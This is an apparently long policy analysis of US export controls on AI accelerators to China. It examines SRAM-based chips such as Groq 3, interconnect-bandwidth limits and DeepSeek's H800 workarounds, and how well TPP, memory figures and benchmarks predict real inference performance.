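Static random-access memory (SRAM) is fast memory on the processor die. Most chips use a small amount of it for caches, but a few AI chips use it as their main memory, which gives them very high bandwidth and very little capacity. Nvidia announced one such chip, the Groq 3 language processing unit (LPU), in March 2026 after licensing technology from the start-up Groq. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB per second, which is 23 times the January ceiling and more than 37 times the H20's bandwidth.

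A model with 70 GB of weights would need at least 140 of these chips. If each token passed through them one after another, reading all the weights would take less than half a millisecond, so a single user could get at most about 2,100 tokens per second, compared with 57 on an H20. Nvidia cites speeds approaching 1,000 tokens per second for each user.

The total DRAM bandwidth reflects almost none of this. An LPU has no directly attached DRAM and reaches outside memory only through other chips on its board. Its links to other LPUs carry a combined 2,500 GB per second in both directions, so even if a regulator counted them all as routes to DRAM, the total would be well under 6,500 GB per second.

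Nvidia says a tray of eight LPUs performs 9.6 quadrillion FP8 operations per second. That is 1,200 trillion per chip, so each chip's TPP is 9,600.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB per second) | Bandwidth of its main memory (GB per second) | Capacity of its main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96 GB |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 3,350 | 80 GB |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 141 GB |
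| Groq 3 | 9,600 | 2,500 at the very most | 150,000 | 0.5 GB |

A TPP of 9,600 is twice the 4,800 limit, so the chip falls under 3A090.a and an exporter needs a licence to send it to China. It is also less than half the January ceiling of 21,000. On the two numbers alone, BIS would consider an application case by case, and the fastest decode chip in the table would look weaker than an H200.

One of the rule's other conditions probably excludes Groq 3 for now. BIS's summary of the rule limits the lenient policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, reads the policy as covering only chips on sale by 13 January 2026, two months before Nvidia announced Groq 3. BIS would then presume that it should refuse a license. But the cutoff appears only in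 the summary, not in the paragraphs that change the regulations, so an exporter might contest this reading.

The remaining conditions would only delay exports. Shipments to China, measured in TPP, can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. A new chip can meet that condition after some months of US sales. The laboratory that checks each shipment wouldn't have to measure the SRAM.

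The question has already come up in practice. In March 2026, sources told Reuters that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for China and had not downgraded them, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*. In August, The Information reported that small shipments would start by the end of the year, with unchanged silicon that already complied with US rules. The chip's TPP is above 4,800, so compliance can hardly mean that it needs no licence. Nvidia called the report incorrect and said that it had no LPU sales in China and no China-specific LPU product in its plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*.

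BIS could close the gap by counting SRAM bandwidth, but counting all of it would cover far too many chips, because every modern processor has SRAM caches. A CPU core that reads 64 bytes from its cache each cycle, at 5 billion cycles per second, moves 320 GB per second, so a CPU with 24 such cores would exceed the January ceiling. A workable definition would have to cover only SRAM that holds a model's weights while the chip runs the model, and whether SRAM is used that way depends on the software as well as the chip.

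A TPP limit restricts SRAM-based chips more effectively than GPUs used for decode, because these chips have much more computing power per gigabyte of memory. The 140 LPUs that hold a 70 GB model have a combined TPP of about 1.3 million, the same as 85 H100s. Cerebras, another maker of SRAM-based chips, builds each one from a whole silicon wafer. Yuan and Long's figures for its WSE-3 imply a TPP of about 2 million, almost a hundred times the January ceiling. The November 2026 limit on remote access, 12 million TPP, equals the combined TPP of 1,250 LPUs, which have 625 GB of memory in total, or of about 760 H100s, which have roughly 60,000 GB.

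That protection weakens when SRAM chips work alongside GPUs. Nvidia designed the Groq 3 LPU to work with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle prefill and the attention step, which uses a large KV cache, while the LPUs run the feed-forward and expert layers and so don't need to store the cache. Rubin chips are far above the January ceilings, but The Information's sources said that Nvidia had rewritten the software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China. BIS names the H200 as one chip eligible for lenient review. Because BIS compares each chip with the ceilings separately, its comparison would not show how fast an H200 and an LPU are together.

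## Interconnect bandwidth

In October 2022, BIS made interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, one of the two conditions in its first 3A090 test. It dropped the condition a year later, after Nvidia slowed the links on two chips and kept selling them in China. Both decisions were about training, but interconnect now matters for inference too, because operators spread the largest models over dozens of chips.

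### Scale-up and scale-out

A data-centre accelerator is usually connected to two networks. The scale-up network joins a small group of chips over fast links, such as NVLink, so that they can work closely together on one model. H100s are grouped in servers of eight chips, and Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems extend the group to a rack of 72. The scale-out network joins the servers or racks to each other through network cards, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers. The scale-out network can connect thousands of chips but carries much less data per chip.

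Export rules add up both directions of a link, while engineers usually quote one. The table gives one direction, so the H100's 900 GB per second becomes 450. The figures for the H800 and the slower InfiniBand card come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek about its hardware. Those for Blackwell and the faster card come from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report by SemiAnalysis.

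| Link | Chips it joins | GB per second per chip, each way |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on the H800 | 8 | 200 |
| NVLink on the H100 | 8 | 450 |
| NVLink on Blackwell chips in servers | 8 | 900 |
| NVLink on Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 racks | 72 | 900 |
| InfiniBand card, 400 gigabits per second | Thousands | 50 |
| InfiniBand card, 800 gigabits per second | Thousands | 100 |

### What training sends over each network

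Chips that work on different texts have to combine their gradients after each batch. Zhao and colleagues report that a training step of DeepSeek-V3 took about 20 seconds, so the chips combined gradients about three times a minute. Gradients can therefore travel over the slower network.

Activations, the intermediate results that each layer of a model passes to the next, travel more often. In pipeline parallelism, a developer puts different layers on different servers, so activations cross the slower network only between one server's last layer and the next server's first. In tensor parallelism, the developer splits every matrix across several chips, which have to exchange partial results up to twice in every layer. Developers usually keep that traffic on the scale-up network.

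Mixture-of-experts models add a third kind of traffic. In almost every layer, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to return. Any chip may need to reach any other, and a large model's experts don't fit in one server, so expert routing uses both networks.

### The October 2022 test

The first 3A090 entry covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 GB per second. Kendler (2022) said in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* that BIS had aimed the entry at only the most advanced chips.

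The rule, as worded in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), counted the transfer rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except those to volatile memory such as HBM. It also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted rate. This partly answers the worry at CSIS that a maker could sell a chip whose speed the buyer would raise later, though an official would still have had to discover the hidden setting.

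The test counted all inputs and outputs, so it included PCIe, a chip's ordinary connection to the rest of its server, as well as NVLink. The table gives bandwidth in GB per second, in both directions.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink | PCIe | Total | Covered by the 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
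| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |

CSIS gives the H800's link speed as 300 GB per second, but DeepSeek, which runs the chips, gives 400. At either speed the H800 fell outside the rule, even though its TPP was more than three times the limit. The rule covered only chips that met both the TPP and link-speed conditions, so Nvidia reduced the link speed and left the arithmetic units unchanged.

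The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the bandwidth condition in October 2023. Its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security, without elaborating. The new rule adds the finding that uncontrolled chips offered nearly the same capability for training, which fits the A800 and H800.

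The public comments contain less explanation than the press release implies. One commenter asked BIS to define how to calculate the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it was keeping the parameter in the revised entry, but the entry doesn't contain it. The reply is probably left over from an earlier draft.

The change also let Nvidia speed up its links again. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the 2023 limits, has 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth, the same as the H100 and more than twice as much as the H800.

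### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The chip's NVLink connection could carry 200 GB per second each way, and DeepSeek achieved about 160. To make up for the slower links, DeepSeek gave every eight-chip server an InfiniBand card for each GPU, with a practical speed of about 40 GB per second per card.

Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism during training because it is inefficient over limited NVLink bandwidth. A rough calculation supports this. When two H100s split a matrix, exchanging the data takes no longer than the arithmetic if the matrix is at least about 4,400 numbers wide. With the H800's slower links, the width has to be about 9,900. DeepSeek-V3 is roughly 7,000 numbers wide, so splitting its matrices would have suited the H100 but left the H800 waiting for data.

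DeepSeek also designed the model's expert routing to reduce network traffic. Each token needs eight of the 256 experts, and if these were in eight different servers, the token would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek divided the experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on one server, and restricted each token to experts from at most four groups. The chips sent a token to each of those servers once, then forwarded it over NVLink to the other chips there that needed it. This cut the number of InfiniBand trips to four or fewer. Sending tokens out in FP8 instead of a 16-bit format also halved the outgoing data. The chips calculated for one part of the batch while data for another part was in transit.

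These workarounds had drawbacks. During training, forwarding data took up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800, so as much as 15 percent of them were moving data instead of training the model. DeepSeek had to write its own communication software and check on smaller models that the restricted routing did not harm accuracy. The pipeline arrangement left chips idle for about 2 of every 20 seconds.

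Overall, the H800s ran at 39 to 44 percent of their peak FP16 speed, depending on how one counts the attention step. Both the slower links and the extra data movement inside the chip that DeepSeek's form of FP8 training requires lowered this figure. The paper has no matching run on H100s, so it doesn't show how much the slower links alone reduced speed.

The number of chips seems to have constrained DeepSeek as well. Its network design could support 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 because of unspecified "policy and regulatory constraints".

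### Was the limit weak or only loose?

DeepSeek's success with the H800 could mean that interconnect limits don't work, or that the 600 GB per second limit was too high. The limit was certainly loose, because it let Nvidia keep NVLink about four times as fast as an InfiniBand card, and DeepSeek's routing relied on that difference.

BIS could not have tightened the bandwidth limit very far. PCIe alone accounts for 128 GB per second on the H800, so a limit below that would have covered any modern chip with a full-speed connection to its server and a high enough TPP. A limit of 200 GB per second would have left Nvidia 72 for NVLink, or 36 each way, which is slower than an InfiniBand card. Forwarding tokens over NVLink would have been pointless, and each token might have needed eight trips over InfiniBand instead of four. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the time spent on routing between servers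 would have roughly doubled. Developers of models that don't use mixture of experts, who rely more on tensor parallelism, would have lost more.

Doubling one kind of traffic, part of which the chip can handle while it calculates, handicaps a chip much less than the loss of arithmetic speed that the TPP and density limits forced on the H20 a year later. A tighter interconnect limit would have made Chinese training more expensive and harder to program, but it could not have replaced a limit on arithmetic.

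The larger mistake was joining the two conditions with "and", because a chip with ten times the H100's arithmetic speed would have needed no licence under 3A090 if its links were slow enough. But a limit on interconnect alone would cover far too much. A server CPU with 128 lanes of fifth-generation PCIe can exchange about 1,000 GB per second, and the 64-port InfiniBand switches in DeepSeek's cluster can each handle 6,400 GB per second, counting both directions.

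### Why inference now depends on the links

A large mixture-of-experts model needs many chips for inference, and the links between them determine how well they share the work. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 670 GB in FP8, and with enough users to keep all the experts busy, the chips have to read all of these weights at every decode step. If 32 H200s hold a single copy, each chip reads about 21 GB per step, which takes 4.4 milliseconds. If the same chips are split into four groups of eight, each group needs its own copy, so each chip reads about 84 GB, which takes 17.5 milliseconds.

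Spreading one copy of a model over more chips, which engineers call wide expert parallelism, makes better use of the memory bandwidth the buyer already has, but the chips have to send more tokens to each other. A limit on interconnect bandwidth can therefore reduce a cluster's useful memory bandwidth even if every chip keeps its full HBM.

Zhao and colleagues estimate how fast such a system could be. In their example, each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to eight routed experts and one shared by all tokens, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. For a model about 7,000 numbers wide, this comes to

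(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 million bytes per layer

An InfiniBand card at 50 GB per second needs about 121 microseconds to send one layer's data. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, calculating one while the other's data travels, so each layer takes twice the transfer time. Over 61 layers, each token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which caps each user's speed at about 67 tokens per second. With links of 900 GB per second between all the chips, as in a 72-chip rack, the cap rises to about 1,200, a figure Zhao and colleagues call purely theoretical. Both caps assume that the calculations never take longer than the transfers, but long texts often make the attention step slower than the transfers.

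DeepSeek's own inference service sends all expert traffic through the network cards instead of NVLink, which frees the GPU's processing blocks for calculation. The H800's slower NVLink therefore made no difference to that part of the service. Operators also often run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and must send the KV cache from one group to the other. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, so the cache for 8,000 tokens crosses a 50 GB per second card in about 11 milliseconds. The same transfer takes about 83 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 405B, which lacks this compression. Either transfer happens once per request, and the slower network can handle it.

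DeepSeek's measurements also support Ma and Patterson's argument that latency matters more than bandwidth for short messages. A 64-byte message took 3.33 microseconds over NVLink and 2.8 microseconds over InfiniBand, measured from the servers' main processors, even though the H800's NVLink has four times the bandwidth. A delay of that size adds less than 3% to a transfer that takes 121 microseconds, but almost half to one that faster links have cut to 6.7 microseconds. Further increases in bandwidth then bring little benefit, and a limit on bandwidth does not affect the delay.

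### Racks of 72 chips against servers of eight

InferenceX v2 tested the effect of the scale-up network on real hardware by running DeepSeek-R1 on systems including GB200 racks and B200 servers. The two systems' chips are closely related and have the same NVLink speed, 900 GB per second each way, but NVLink connects 72 chips in the rack and only eight in the server. Connecting more than eight B200s requires InfiniBand between servers.

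Patel and colleagues compared the systems at a fixed speed per user, because an operator can raise total output by making each user wait longer.

| Speed for each user | Output per GPU, GB200 rack compared with B200 server |
|---|---|
| 60 tokens per second | Slightly less than three times as high |
| 130 tokens per second | Almost the same, and the rack cost more per token |

The difference at 60 tokens per second is too large to come from the chips themselves, since the version in the rack has at most about 11 percent more TPP. Nvidia supplied the hardware and its engineers helped tune the settings, but both systems are Nvidia's, so there is little reason to suspect a bias towards the rack. The benchmark uses random text and does not reuse earlier results, so the absolute speeds would differ in a commercial service. SemiAnalysis has also published much larger gains for racks over the H100,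 up to 100-fold for the GB300, but those comparisons change the chip generation as well as the network, and the largest also compares FP4 on the rack with FP8 on the H100.

At 130 tokens per second, each chip handles so few users at once that the work fits inside a single server's NVLink network, and the other 64 chips in the rack provide no benefit. Patel and colleagues found the same with the newer GB300 and B300. At high speeds per user, B300 servers connected by InfiniBand matched the GB300 rack, although the rack's links had nine times the bandwidth. The small batches did not fill even the slower links, so latency limited performance.

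This seems to contradict DeepSeek's estimate, in which faster links raise the speed per user from 67 to 1,200 tokens per second. That estimate keeps the batch at 32 tokens per chip, but an operator can also raise the speed per user by making the batch smaller. With 16 tokens per chip, DeepSeek's formula gives a cap of about 135 tokens per second over InfiniBand, though the chips produce fewer tokens in total. Fast links mainly let an operator serve many users quickly at the same time, which makes each token cheaper.

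Much of the commercial market serves users at slower speeds, where interconnect bandwidth matters. The median provider of DeepSeek-R1 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, served each user at about 35 tokens per second, though one offered 167. An interconnect limit would therefore raise the cost of ordinary large-scale service much more than it would slow the fastest services.

### Can a buyer add the network later?

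A limit on a chip's interconnect bandwidth caps how fast each chip in a cluster can communicate, even if the buyer adds better switches and network cards. That equipment can partly make up for slow chips, but it can't make a chip send data faster than its own connections allow. An H800 can't exceed 200 GB per second each way over NVLink, and its network card has to work through a PCIe connection of 64 GB per second each way. Zhao and colleagues note that loading KV caches from a server's main memory can also fill the PCIe connection and slow down expert routing.

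The objection is much stronger when applied to the number of chips that share the fast links. A regulator who checked only each chip's interconnect bandwidth would see no difference between the B200 and GB200, yet the GB200 rack produced almost three times as much per GPU at moderate speeds. DeepSeek's formula gives a similar result for restricted chips. If switches had connected all the chips in its example over links as slow as the H800's, the cap would have been about 270 tokens per second, four times the figure for InfiniBand, so even a chip with reduced links could benefit greatly from a larger scale-up network.

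Buyers can extend the scale-out network at a modest price. Zhao and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's network design costs about $4,400 per GPU for a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network that supports more chips. The lower figure is less than half the reported price of an H20. Buyers can also use Ethernet, which had delays of 3.6 to 5.6 microseconds in DeepSeek's measurements, compared with 2.8 to 3.7 for InfiniBand.

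The chip entries don't cover this equipment because BIS did not intend them to apply to telecommunications equipment or its parts. A separate end-use rule covers some of it by requiring a licence for certain components and equipment if the exporter knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet. The definition doesn't include network speed.

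That rule also depends on what the exporter knows at the time. One commenter warned that an operator could buy a system below the threshold and quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers. BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputer operators to its list of restricted buyers, and that it did not expect exporters to obtain a statement from every computer user in China.

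## How well specifications predict measured performance

An export limit works only if the specification it targets predicts how much work a buyer can get out of the chip. The H800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but slower links, and GB200 chips in a rack of 72 produced up to three times as much output as B200s in servers of eight. Researchers have tested how well specifications predict performance using simulations and benchmarks, mostly for inference.

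### Simulated chips that comply with the rules

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, worked out which parts of a chip the US rules limit, then simulated a large range of compliant designs to find those that run language models fastest. The optimised designs were 4 percent faster in prefill and 27 percent faster in decode than a chip that the rules restrict.

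The difference between the two gains fits the roofline model, since a designer who can't add arithmetic speed can still improve memory. How much the result matters depends on the restricted chip. The A100's TPP is only 4 percent above the 4,800 limit, so a compliant chip could match an A100 far more easily than an H100.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well a limit predicts the speed at which a chip runs a model. TPP predicts speed well if designs with the same TPP run at similar speeds. Adding architectural limits to the existing measures made the spread of speeds up to 42.4 times narrower than with peak arithmetic speed alone. For example, if designs with equal TPP took between 10 and 52.4 milliseconds to produce a token, that reduction would shrink the range to one millisecond. Other combinations of limits narrowed the spread less.

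The H100 and H200 are a small real example, because only their memory figures tell them apart.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose a similar change to the data-centre test. They argue that the rules could specify architectural features that leave a gaming chip inherently poor at AI, instead of asking what use the maker intended. One such feature might be memory capacity. A card with 16 GB runs most games well, but it can't hold a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 35 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. An official could check a memory limit without reading advertisements, though a buyer could still spread the model over several cards.

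*A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning, Wentzlaff and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier simulator and gives an idea of how accurate such simulations can be. The simulator divides each matrix into tiles and follows them from main memory through the chip's internal buffers to its arithmetic units. The paper compares the predicted times with real runs on Nvidia, AMD and Google chips. The average error for language model inference was 4.1 percent, and most of it came from decode.

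They also found that a chip could lose half its arithmetic capability and half its buffers and still keep 95.3 percent of its inference performance, even though its TPP would fall by half. In another design, they replaced HBM with ordinary DRAM, which is slower but can hold more. Larger batches made up for the lost bandwidth, so total output was 1.42 times an A100's and output per dollar was 3.41 times as high. Memory bandwidth alone would therefore also be a poor measure of a chip, at least for an operator who cares more about total output than about speed for each user.

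### A modelled index for agent workloads

An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, using software tools. Each step adds to a history that the chip has to keep in its KV cache and reread. The research group Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index around this workload. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index as covering memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

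A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate also depends on whether the chip supports low-precision arithmetic. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200.

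No single specification differs that much. The GB300 has 3.8 times the H200's TPP, about twice its memory capacity and NVLink speed, and roughly 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. The performance gap is probably larger partly because the weights take up a fixed amount of memory, so the space left for caches grows faster than total capacity. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 800 GB. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 41 GB per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s that shares one copy of the weights has about 277 GB left per chip, nearly seven times as much.

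Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold measured on agent workloads and 2.6-fold measured by peak FP8 speed. Because shipments are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent probability that growth in agent capacity was between 4.2-fold and 5.1-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 percent of the agent capacity but half of the peak FP8 speed.

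TPP must have grown a little faster than FP8 speed, because FP4 raises the TPP of B300s and GB300s by half. But even if every Blackwell chip sold had been one of those two, TPP would have grown less than 3.3-fold. The gap also affects the November 2026 limit on remote access. About 200 GB300s or 760 H200s reach its cap of 12 million TPP, but by Epoch AI's index, the GB300s could serve about twice as many agents as the H200s.

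The index is calculated from specifications, so it doesn't prove that real output grew 4.6-fold. It leaves out software maturity and depends on the chosen workload. Short requests with little cached text would make arithmetic more important and bring the index closer to TPP. Epoch AI checked the index against measurements for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The ratios between chips are right only if every chip falls short by the same fraction, and benchmarks suggest that the shortfall varies a great deal.

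### Measured agent sessions

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measures how well real chips serve coding agents. The benchmark, published by SemiAnalysis, uses 393 recorded sessions of the firm's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers anonymised the text but kept the pattern of repetition between requests, and replayed the sessions on their original schedule for different numbers of simultaneous users. Chips can take more than 95 percent of the input from the KV cache. In runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

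The benchmark divides output by total cost of ownership, which includes hardware and running costs. On Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, B300s using FP4 produced 12 times as much output per dollar as H100s. The gap predicted from TPP would have been much smaller. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's TPP per dollar at only 2.57 times the H200's, and the H100 and H200 have the same TPP. Memory capacity probably explains a large part of the difference. Eight H100s have about 240 GB left for caches after storing the model's weights in 8-bit form, while eight B300s storing them in 4-bit form have almost 2,000 GB.

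Comparing the B300 with the B200 shows more clearly which specifications matter, because the two chips are similar. The table's figures for ordinary requests come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, as published in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*.

| Measure | B300 relative to B200 |
|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 |
| TPP | 1.5 |
| Memory capacity | 1.5 |
| MLPerf output, DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 |
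| MLPerf output, gpt-oss 120B | 1.2 |
| MLPerf output, Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.99 |
| AgentX output per dollar, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 1 |

TPP overstates the B300's advantage in every test. The Qwen3-VL result is the weakest evidence because different companies submitted the two entries and used different software. AgentX also shows where the B300's extra memory helps. With 384 agent sessions running at once, eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache in HBM, which held 91 percent of the tokens they needed. Eight B200s had room for only 22 million, which held 73 percent of the tokens they needed even with about half as many sessions. Most of the rest came from the server's slower main memory.

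The size of a chip's advantage also depends on how many users it serves at once. H200s serving DeepSeek V4 Pro were competitive with B200s on output per dollar when there were few simultaneous users. With many users, the H200s ran out of HBM, and moving caches to and from main memory made the delays unreasonably long. No single ratio between the two chips would be accurate for both light and heavy use.

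Software alone can change how chips rank. Until 21 August 2026, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 on output per dollar when each ran a different open-source serving program. Inferact, a software company, and Nvidia then improved the B200's program, and the B200 produced more per dollar than the MI355X. In another test, on the model MiniMax M3, one way of dividing the work between GB200s sent returning sessions to chips that didn't hold their caches. The chips reused cached results for only 28.8 percent of tokens, when 96 percent was possible, and produced 0.6 times as much as with a simpler set-up.

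This affects older chips most because programmers spend less time on them. Quilici and colleagues say that Hopper chips performed poorly on Kimi K3 partly because of the model's size (2.8 trillion parameters) and partly because neither Nvidia nor the volunteers and companies that maintain the software had focused on tuning it for Hopper. A Chinese laboratory that had only H200s would have a strong reason to do that tuning itself. Benchmarks of restricted or older chips may therefore understate the performance a determined buyer could get from them.

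### The claimed 30-fold advantage

Nvidia advertises the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 in inference. IFP examined this claim in December 2025, when the US government was considering H200 exports, and divided it into three parts.

Adjusting for number formats, networking and price removes a factor of about 18 from the GB200's advantage over the H200 in Nvidia's test, reducing it from 30-fold to about 1.7-fold per dollar. Number formats account for a factor of 2, because Nvidia ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. IFP removed this factor because H200s can also use 4-bit weights and few developers were using the faster FP4 units. Networking accounts for another factor of 3.5. Nvidia tested a large mixture-of-experts model at high speed for each user, which suits racks of 72 linked chips better than H200s in groups of eight. Price accounts for a factor of 2.5, because a buyer can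 get more H200s for the same money.

The networking factor depends on how the buyer uses the chips. At four tokens per second for each user, the GB200's advantage is 5-fold instead of 30-fold, according to Nvidia's figures. After IFP's other two adjustments, the chips are about equal per dollar. But IFP also assumes that buyers could link H200s in larger groups. Nvidia once marketed a switch that could connect 256 Hopper chips, but now supports groups of eight. Google linked 16 A100s in 2020 by joining two systems of eight. Industry experts told IFP that if Chinese buyers can't do something similar, the H200 would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much per token for typical large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds.

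IFP's price factor also looks too high. At the cloud rental prices in its analysis, an eight-chip B200 server is about 1.6 times as expensive as an H200 server, not 2.5 times. IFP checks its result against a test in which a B200 using FP8, without a large NVLink network, was 4.3 times as fast as an H200. Dividing that speedup by 1.6 instead of 2.5 would give the B200 an advantage of about 2.7 times per dollar.

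The 4.3-fold result is surprisingly large, since the B200 has only 2.3 times the H200's TPP, 1.7 times its memory bandwidth and twice its NVLink speed. Nvidia ran the test and had an incentive to tune its newest product well, so some of the difference may come from software.

The table lists estimates of how much better Blackwell is than Hopper. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı* reports Nvidia's most recent claim, which comes from running AgentX.

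| Comparison | Blackwell's advantage over Hopper |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, B300 and H200 | 1.7 per chip |
| TPP, B300 and H200 | 3.4 per chip |
| IFP's adjusted estimate, GB200 and H200 | 1 to 1.7 per dollar, or up to 5 without large H200 networks |
| Epoch AI's index, GB300 and H200 | 8 per chip |
| AgentX with Qwen3.5, B300 and H100 | 12 per dollar |
| Nvidia's claim, GB200 and H200 | 30 per chip |
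| Nvidia's claim with Kimi K3, GB300 rack and Hopper | 80 per megawatt |

These numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. Some of the gap between IFP and AgentX comes from the H100, which has much less memory than the H200. The rest probably reflects longer texts and better use of FP4 in 2026. IFP's finding of near parity for most inference was reasonable for 2025 workloads, but it seems to understate the difference between chips for agents with long histories.

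Buyers care about output per dollar, and computer benchmarks have included price for decades. According to The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test*, Jim Gray, then at the computer maker Tandem, introduced price/performance for database systems in 1985. Price/performance would make a poor export limit, because a chip maker could get under it by raising the price, and a buyer with government subsidies might still pay.

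### Could a benchmark replace the data sheet?

A law could set its threshold on a benchmark score instead of a specification, and several organisations already run suitable tests. Like AgentX, AA-AgentPerf replays real coding sessions. It increases the number of agents until the system can no longer meet a target (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target is 20 tokens per second for each agent, with the first token arriving within 10 seconds in most cases. MLPerf has also added agent workloads, according to NVIDIA (2026).

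A regulator would first have to decide who runs the performance test. Chip makers normally want high scores, but a maker hoping to export a chip would want a low one, and the score depends partly on software the maker writes. The maker could submit a mediocre set-up, obtain the licence and release better software after delivery. Even when everyone acts in good faith, results can differ depending on who sets up the system. In AgentPerf's first results, Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and MI355X itself and warned that those two might have more room to improve.

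BIS could use the highest published score, as it does for speeds listed in brochures. But software can raise a chip's score after it has shipped, while its TPP stays the same. Under the January 2026 policy, independent American laboratories already test chips bound for China, so BIS could ask them to run the benchmark. Someone would still have to tune the software for every new chip.

Choosing the test model is just as difficult, because chip rankings vary by model. On MiniMax M3, B200 and B300 servers beat Nvidia's racks on output per dollar, while on DeepSeek V4 Pro the racks were among Nvidia's most competitive systems. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one eight-chip B200 server. Testing with a fixed model also wouldn't account for Chinese developers designing models around the chips they have, as DeepSeek did with the H800. If BIS tested several models, it would have to decide how to weight them,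 and chip makers would lobby over the weights.

Any benchmark chosen for export limits would soon be out of date. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that static benchmarks quickly become obsolete and that participants often submit software built only for the test. AgentPerf's longest requests have about 131,000 tokens, and Artificial Analysis already plans to extend them to a million. It keeps its test sessions private so that companies can't tune for them, but if the law relied on them, an exporter couldn't calculate in advance whether a chip needed a licence. AgentX's data is open for anyone to check, which also lets anyone optimise for it.

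A benchmark also needs a finished chip with working software, so factories can't use one to screen their customers' designs. A simulator like the one by Zhang and colleagues could estimate performance before manufacture, but a factory would need details of buffers and memory connections that may be missing from its customer's files.

A calculated score like Epoch AI's index avoids some of these problems. An exporter could work it out from specifications and a fixed formula, and later software updates wouldn't change it. BIS would still have to choose the workload the formula describes and revise it as models change. Benchmarks could help by showing when chips with similar scores no longer do similar amounts of work. For this purpose BIS would want the best result anyone has achieved on each chip, including those that Chinese developers publish, because a chip's maker might deliberately submit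 a slow result.

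## Does inference scaling make memory bandwidth decisive?

When BIS wrote its first limits in 2022, developers improved their models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more data. Since late 2024 they have also relied on inference scaling, using more computing power when the model runs. A reasoning model, for example, writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It generates this extra text during decode, when memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck, so several analysts have argued that BIS should limit bandwidth as well as TPP.

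### The argument and its premises

Somala, in *Ban the H20*, made this argument in the policy newsletter ChinaTalk while Nvidia was still selling the H20 to China, and IFP made a similar one in 2025. It has four premises:

1. The capability of AI systems now depends heavily on inference.
2. Memory bandwidth is the main limit on inference.
3. A chip can have high memory bandwidth and still stay under a TPP limit.
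4. Chinese buyers can't get that much bandwidth from anyone else.

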